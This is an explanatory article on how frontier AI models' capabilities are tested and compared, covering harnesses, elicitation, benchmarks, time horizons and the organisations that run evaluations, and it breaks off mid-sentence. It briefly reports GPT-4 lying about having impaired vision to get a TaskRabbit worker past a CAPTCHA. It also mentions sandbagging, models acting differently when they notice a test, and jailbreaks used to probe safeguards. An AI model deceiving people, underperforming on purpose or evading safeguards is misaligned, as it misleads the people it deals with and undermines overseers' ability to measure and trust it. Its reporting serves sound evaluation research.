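# How the capabilities of frontier AI models are evaluated, and by whom

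## What is an AI evaluation, and who carries one out?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Some evaluations measure general ability in areas such as mathematics or software engineering. Others test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. Governments and independent researchers run evaluations too, partly to check what the developers claim.

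Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models (ones that can do a wide variety of tasks) among the most capable in existence at the time. The boundary is loose. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) counted a model as frontier if it came close to or exceeded the average ability of the best existing models and also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They added the second condition because researchers understand novel models less well. The first is a little circular, since one has to test a model to know whether it is among those most worth testing. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a way around this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work. The computing power used in training gives a rough forecast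 of a model's ability before testing, though the institute concedes that this proxy could miss some risky systems.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a tester sets up a practice server that is isolated from the internet. The tester leaves a security flaw open and hides a secret string of characters, the flag, in a file on the server, then asks a model to get in and report the string. Security trainers call this format "capture the flag", and the AI Security Institute uses it extensively.

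The server and the instruction together make up the *task*. A model's result on one server with one flaw is some evidence of how well it handles that kind of flaw, but little evidence of how well it handles others. The AI Security Institute found, for example, that the same model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. Testers therefore use many tasks.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs other software to attack anything. This software, the *harness*, which many researchers call scaffolding, gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the server test, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the model finds the flag or uses up its allotted time or computing power.

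*Elicitation* is the tester's effort to bring out the model's best performance. The tester can reword the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's output is, add tools, allow more computing power, or train the model further on similar problems. This is necessary because a model can fail for more than one reason. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that never finds the flag may lack the skill, or the harness may have cut off output that the model needed to read. ARC Evals, a team that ran some of the first tests of this sort, concluded in an August 2023 report that the quality of scaffolding and prompting made a significant difference to what its agents could do. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is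 called sandbagging.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. This happens if the tester tunes the instructions on the same servers that later count towards the score, so the institute keeps two separate sets of tasks. But underestimating a model is the more troublesome error. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, evaluations establish lower bounds on ability and cannot determine upper ones. A model that fails to capture the flag might still succeed with a different harness or more effort.

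*Scoring* a captured flag is easy because the string is either right or wrong. A tester can also give partial credit, such as for finding the flaw but not exploiting it, which shows how close a model is to success. Open-ended answers are harder to score. Human experts can grade them, or a second language model can apply a marking scheme that experts wrote. The institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts.

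A score also needs something to compare it with. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model from OpenAI, scores about 41% on a set of questions called the Virology Capabilities Test. Without the human experts' score of 22%, that would look like a failing mark. When the concern is what a model helps people do, the natural comparison is between people who use the model and similar people who don't. The model's uplift is how much better people do at a task with it than without it.

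*Eval Factsheets* (2025) instead divides an evaluation under five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment (which covers reliability and validity). These headings suit someone documenting a test. The division into tasks, harness, elicitation and scoring is more useful for seeing why two tests of the same model give different results.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The same practice server can serve three quite different tests.

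A *capability evaluation* tests whether the model can break in when someone tells it to. A refusal hides the ability that the tester wants to measure, so the AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also asks for a way to switch off the surrounding filters.

A *propensity evaluation* measures how often the model breaks in without being asked. The tester might give it a routine job, such as repairing a slow program, without mentioning an attack, and leave the vulnerable server within reach, with something on it that would make the job easier. Elicitation needs more care here, because a tester who pushes the model towards the server is no longer observing what it tends to do. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as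 a result.

Propensities differ from capabilities in their mathematics too. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university examinations. In its usual form the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever takes the test, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $\theta = b$ the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. A tendency can hurt by being too strong or too weak. So they replace the single difficulty with a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and multiply two curves:

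$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the peak of the hill-shaped curve to 1. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and both a reckless chooser and a timid one will miss it. The same pattern applies to the practice server. A model that a company has asked to probe the company's own server fails if it is too cautious to try anything, and also if it continues into a neighbouring server.

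They tested this on mild traits, including a preference for red over blue and an aversion to risk, and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The result is encouraging, but these traits are quite different from a tendency to hack unprompted. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argued in 2024 that no approach existed for measuring the propensities that would govern how autonomous systems use their abilities, especially in novel situations, and a framework that works for colour preference does not yet disprove that. Propensity testing is also limited in practice. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has a chapter on propensities, but it contains only one assessment, which tests whether the model's output contradicts what it has learned.

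A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the public version of the model refuses to help with the break-in, and whether the filters and monitoring around it catch requests that the model fails to refuse. The tester acts as an attacker, asking outright, rewording the request, or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A prompt that gets past the protections is called a jailbreak, and the organised search for such weaknesses is a form of red-teaming. This work is specialised, and NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network of government institutes, leaves it out of scope.

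None of these results can substitute for another. A model may break in easily when told to, never try it unasked, and still do it for any member of the public who says the task is homework. A weak model with no safeguards may be less worrying than a strong one behind a good filter, if someone can remove the filter.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare many models. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top. It can then no longer distinguish between them, and someone has to write a harder one. Researchers also look for measures that outlast a single benchmark. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured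 by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A general programming benchmark compares models with one another, while a *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Both can draw on much the same skill, but the design of a dangerous-capability evaluation starts from the harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which uses cybersecurity as its example, recommends that before writing any tasks, designers begin with the decision the result will inform and a threat model, which is an account of who might attack what and how. A top programming score shows that a model writes good code, but not whether it can find a flaw in someone else's system, exploit it, make good decisions once inside, and avoid detection. Shevlane and colleagues include all of these abilities under cyber-offence.

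The two kinds of test also need different amounts of effort. A fair ranking requires testers to treat every model similarly, while a tester checking for danger must try as hard as a determined attacker would, using methods fitted to the particular model, which makes the results harder to compare. The AI Security Institute lists this among its unsolved design questions. Testers will keep using automated benchmarks for both purposes because they are cheap and quick, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the American standards agency, acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

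A *capability threshold* turns a dangerous-capability result into a decision. It is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or other action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds in the framework that OpenAI had in force in 2025. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then had to apply security controls and safeguards. It reached "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and development then had to halt until the protections met a stricter standard.

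To judge from results on a practice server whether a model has reached such a level, someone has to decide which scores on which tasks would count, preferably before running them. The AI Security Institute says it is still working towards this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

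### Origins

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2021. The following year the Center set up an evaluation team, ARC Evals, under Beth Barnes, who also came from OpenAI. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had asked the Center to test GPT-4. The testers examined whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and stay hidden on a server. In one supervised exercise, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) by hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision. The Center concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude it tested did not appear able to replicate on their own.

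That May, Shevlane and colleagues, from organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center, argued for testing both a model's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them. By the time ARC Evals published its method in August, it had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Governments followed in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United Kingdom turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States founded an institute within NIST. That institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed again in October 2026. In December 2023, ARC Evals separated from its parent and became METR, an independent nonprofit.

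### Who evaluates

The field is still small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the number of organisations at a few dozen worldwide. Developers' own teams know a model best and have the deepest access to it. They usually publish their results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. But they also have an obvious interest in a good result. Third-party evaluators, which are bodies outside the developer that test its models with or without its cooperation, don't directly share that interest. However, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a private evaluator that relies on developers for its income has a reason to keep them happy. Government institutes are more independent and can use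 classified information, but they require more public resources.

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. In the closest arrangement so far, an embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

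One organisation can fill several of the evaluator roles in the table. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its 2025 tests of GPT-5 as a partnership and those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. In September 2026, METR summarised its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

| Kind of evaluator | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
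| Developer's own team | OpenAI | Tests its own models before release and compares the results with its thresholds |
| Outsider with public access | Palisade Research | Studies what models can do, using versions open to any customer |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for risks to the public and to national security, in some cases before release |
| Invited private evaluator | METR | Tests for autonomous capabilities, often by arrangement with the developer |
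| Benchmark maker | Epoch AI | Writes and maintains fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can compare models |

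## How is general capability compared across developers' models?

Developers choose which results to put in their system cards and how to run the tests, so comparing cards is a poor way to tell which model is better. Outside testers put models from different developers on one scale mainly by running every model on a single benchmark, combining many benchmarks into an index, or estimating how long a task each model can complete. User votes are another way to compare models.

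### A single benchmark

FrontierMath is an example of the simplest method. It consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model can write and run short Python programs before submitting a final answer, and its score is the share of problems it gets right. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

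These numbers are easy to understand, but they cover only mathematics and only one way of running the model. Running a model differently can change its score a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models if it is far too hard or far too easy for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

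Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, has no fixed list of problems. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. Because the models are rated against one another, there is no maximum score. But visitors vote for the answer they like, and those who can't solve a problem may well choose a wrong answer because it is more fluent. Ratings of this kind also need many voters, while the method used by Ho and colleagues needs none, which they count as an advantage.

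### An index of many benchmarks

Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It resembles item response theory, except that it works with a model's average score on a whole benchmark, where item response theory uses the answer to each question. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is gentle for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard problems.

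The formula makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one each have a slope of 2. Model A took only the easy one and scored 73%, while model B took only the hard one and scored 27%. A third model, M, took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one.

Since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, M's capability is 1 unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 1 unit below that of the hard one. The benchmarks are therefore 2 units apart, so we can place the easy one at 0 and the hard one at 2. A's 73% on the easy benchmark is $\sigma(1)$, which puts A at 0.5. B's 27% on the hard benchmark is $\sigma(-1)$, which puts B at 1.5. B is therefore 1 unit more capable than A, despite its lower score.

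The easy benchmark would be saturated for stronger models. Two models with capabilities of 3 and 4 would score 99.8% and almost exactly 100% on it, a difference that a single mislabelled answer could hide. On the hard benchmark, they would score 88% and 98%.

In practice, researchers don't know the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer program estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method depends on overlap. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the public index fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a medium setting of GPT-5 at 150. A difference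 of 20 points is therefore the distance between those two models, but because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

The table lists some of the leading scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The values come from several editions of Epoch's data, which differ slightly.

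| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 167 | |

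By this measure, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. The order of models with similar scores is uncertain because their intervals can overlap, as they do for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

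Epoch AI has also used the index to compare groups of models. It found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe a model fully. Their predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham found that two components account for most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Coding results are therefore a better guide than the index for someone choosing a model for programming.

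The inputs also have problems. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different harnesses. Epoch's selection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The method also treats each benchmark as one unit, so splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a rival index that is a weighted average of scores on its component tests. An average is easier to follow, but its value shifts whenever a component changes, and a component can depend on a debatable scoring rule. One component of the September 2026 version has 657 office workflows, such as finance and sales tasks. Each workflow earns credit for the share of objectives completed, or zero if the model breaks the rules. GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5% under this scoring, but it completed every objective without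 a breach on only 41.6% of the workflows. On the full index, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53 points in early September, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

An index can also show whether progress is speeding up. In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to examine the company's models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ho and colleagues had tested their own method of detecting such changes on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, and METR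 also looked at evidence other than the scores.

### The time horizon

A reader may not be able to tell from an ECI of 167 what a model can do. METR's time horizon is meant to express capability in a more familiar unit.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates.

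METR then runs a model about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as before, to predict success from the logarithm of the task's length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls with each doubling of $t$. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the fitted curve crosses those success rates.

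On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two values determine the whole curve. The two lengths are $\log_2(289/27) \approx 3.42$ doublings apart. Over that distance the logarithm of the odds changes from 0 (even odds) to $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Dividing gives $\beta \approx 0.41$ per doubling. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the predicted success rate is

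$$\sigma(-0.41 \times 0.73) \approx 43\%.$$

For a one-hour task the same calculation gives about 71%.

This curve is very gradual. A model with a horizon of almost five hours fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but completes many tasks that would take a person all day. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

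A model with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its horizon at the time, the model succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation that the curve treats as chance comes from differences between tasks of the same length.

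The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work by itself, which is another common misreading. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent values by up to 20%. The series covers models from several developers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of their horizons: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours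 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The last of those values has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can't determine the upper end of the curve without tasks that a model fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks available. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. It reported three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also doesn't measure every model, and in August the page still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

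METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

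### How much weight the horizon can bear

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length added almost no difficulty for the models. Outside that range, the assumption held fairly well. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

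This might explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, because the best models were passing through the flat stretch that year, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The ECI doesn't use human times, and Epoch AI still found that its growth had sped up by 90% in April 2024. The two measures also correlate across models. In Ho and colleagues' data, a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), better than most single benchmarks did among those with enough data to compare.

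The human times are another weak point. Critics have long complained about METR's testers, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimated how much errors in these times would matter. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

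This makes sense because mistiming every tester by the same factor would change all the horizons but not how fast they grow. However, the analysis doesn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. A program can score each task, no task involves working with other people, and few penalise mistakes. METR's human testers also start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish it much sooner. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to areas outside software, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar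 exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Leading models had passed 50% on METR's tasks of similar length months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from this and similar data from Google that forecasts that extend METR's curve greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

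He is right about the level, and "16 hours" does not mean two days of a researcher's job. His claim about growth is harder to assess because it rests on the 80% success level, while the OpenAI rates above roughly doubled or better in seven months. The task lengths are also estimates, and the mix of tasks that researchers give agents may change as the agents improve. The gap matters less for comparing different developers' models, which is the horizon's best use, if both models' performance drops by about the same amount between tidy tasks and messy ones, though no one seems to have tested whether it does.

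### Saturation and faulty problems

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. That autumn, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, so after a little over a year it could no longer separate the best models.

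Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found errors in the grading of one problem and the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores. In May, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of Tier 4's original 50 problems and removed 7. If the faults in those 19 problems had all caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. The gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is therefore larger than the difference in the models' ability.

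Epoch found errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers of FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore matter less for comparing models than for judging how close AI had come to research mathematics based on the old scores.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified could make models' scores too low or too high. The benchmark contains 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in real open-source software, and each repair is checked with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a more reliable selection of tasks from an older benchmark. The technology site The Decoder reported that in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark,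 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

Bad tests lower a score and prior exposure to the solutions raises it, so it is hard to say whether the published results were too high or too low. A developer whose training data happened to include more of the solutions would also have ranked higher without its model being any better at programming. OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability. Ho and colleagues had already seen a sign of this problem, since the benchmark's scores were worse than useless for predicting time horizons in their data.

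A saturated benchmark still has some value, because a new model that does badly on it probably has a problem. Combining benchmarks into an index helps preserve a long record after the individual tests are saturated. But an index can't measure capability beyond the level its hardest benchmark tests. Ho and colleagues note that their difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet.

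### Who owns the test

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. The worry was that OpenAI could have trained on the questions. The following month Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, conceded that Epoch should have been more open with contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the material for training.

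According to Epoch's account of the GPT-5.4 tests, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. No other developer had any of this material. Epoch withheld the rest, so it can check whether a model has learned the answers, because such a model should do better on the part that OpenAI had.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held by Epoch alone |
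|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and in Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5 Pro had earlier shown a similar pattern, as five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved came from Epoch's private part. This is decent evidence against large-scale memorisation, but it can't rule out a smaller advantage. The private part of Tier 4 has only 20 problems, so even a gap of 30 percentage points could be due to chance. The check is weaker still in Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI had the questions for both columns, and a company can practise on a question, or pay someone to solve it, without having the official solution.

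Other measures have similar ties. Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' work on the index, and two of the five authors work there. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, and they published their code, so others can repeat the calculation with different benchmarks.

Published questions would soon end up in training data, so evaluators usually keep a private test set that no developer has seen. But to test a closed model, they normally have to send the questions through a company's computers. For its private tasks, METR requires providers of open models to keep no data. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. FrontierMath's first version dates from November 2024, and Epoch announced the scale of the benchmark's errors a year and a half later. If the questions had been public, outside mathematicians would probably have noticed some of the errors sooner.

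Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark avoids much of this by using unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 problems from a public collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. Because no answer key existed, a sponsor couldn't obtain one and an author couldn't make mistakes in it, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, about two problems, so the benchmark can barely distinguish between models that are weaker than it.

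## How is a dangerous capability measured?

Evaluators use targeted tests to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or take over a company's network, because its rank on a general index doesn't show this. They first describe how the harm could happen and identify the step that holds most attackers back. They then build a safe task that requires the same ability and run the model on it, usually with its refusals removed. Finally, they compare the result with what people can do and judge whether it crosses a threshold.

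### From a route to harm to a threshold

The steps needed to cause harm matter because a model may do well at one that was never an obstacle. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need information, a plan, materials, and the practical skill to make experiments work. A model that repeats information already in libraries adds little to the risk, but one that made up for missing practical skill would add a lot. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore looks for capabilities that would remove an existing barrier for malicious actors or create a new way to cause harm.

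The barrier depends on the attacker. A state weapons programme employs virologists, so a model that answers virology questions may only save it time. The same answers could help a lone novice who would otherwise give up. AISI points out that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether evaluators chose the right step to test.

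Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they need a proxy task that takes similar skills but does no damage, such as attacking a simulated network or growing a harmless virus. The prompts also have to match the kind of attacker being considered. For inexperienced attackers, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems, because an expert's well-aimed question may draw out an answer that a novice would never get.

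Running the most realistic tests on every model would take too long. In 2024 AISI described a three-tier system that it hoped to adopt. In the first tier, automated tests take a few days and cover many areas. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend a week or two on elicitation tailored to the model. The last tier takes several weeks and can include a study of human volunteers and red-teaming by specialists. The specialists either work through a defined criminal scenario with the model or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. The first tier is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss a danger, testers won't run the longer tests that might have caught it.

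The result of a comparison with humans can depend on whether evaluators recruit novices or experts, how long they give them, whether they allow internet access, and how they keep participants motivated. A model can easily outperform a novice without internet access, but this reveals little about what the model adds to the resources attackers already have. Evaluators who set threshold scores only after seeing the results can find a reason to conclude that a model falls just short.

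### Ruling a capability out, and ruling it in

An easy stand-in task is mainly useful for ruling a capability out. Suppose that attacking a company's well-defended network takes every skill needed to attack an undefended practice network, and several more. A model that can't take over the practice network can't take over the company's network either. But a model that succeeds on the practice network may still lack the additional skills.

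Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Say that testers initially see a 20% chance that a model could carry out the real attack. A model that could do so would pass the easy test 95% of the time, and a model that couldn't would still pass half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the dangerous capability drops to

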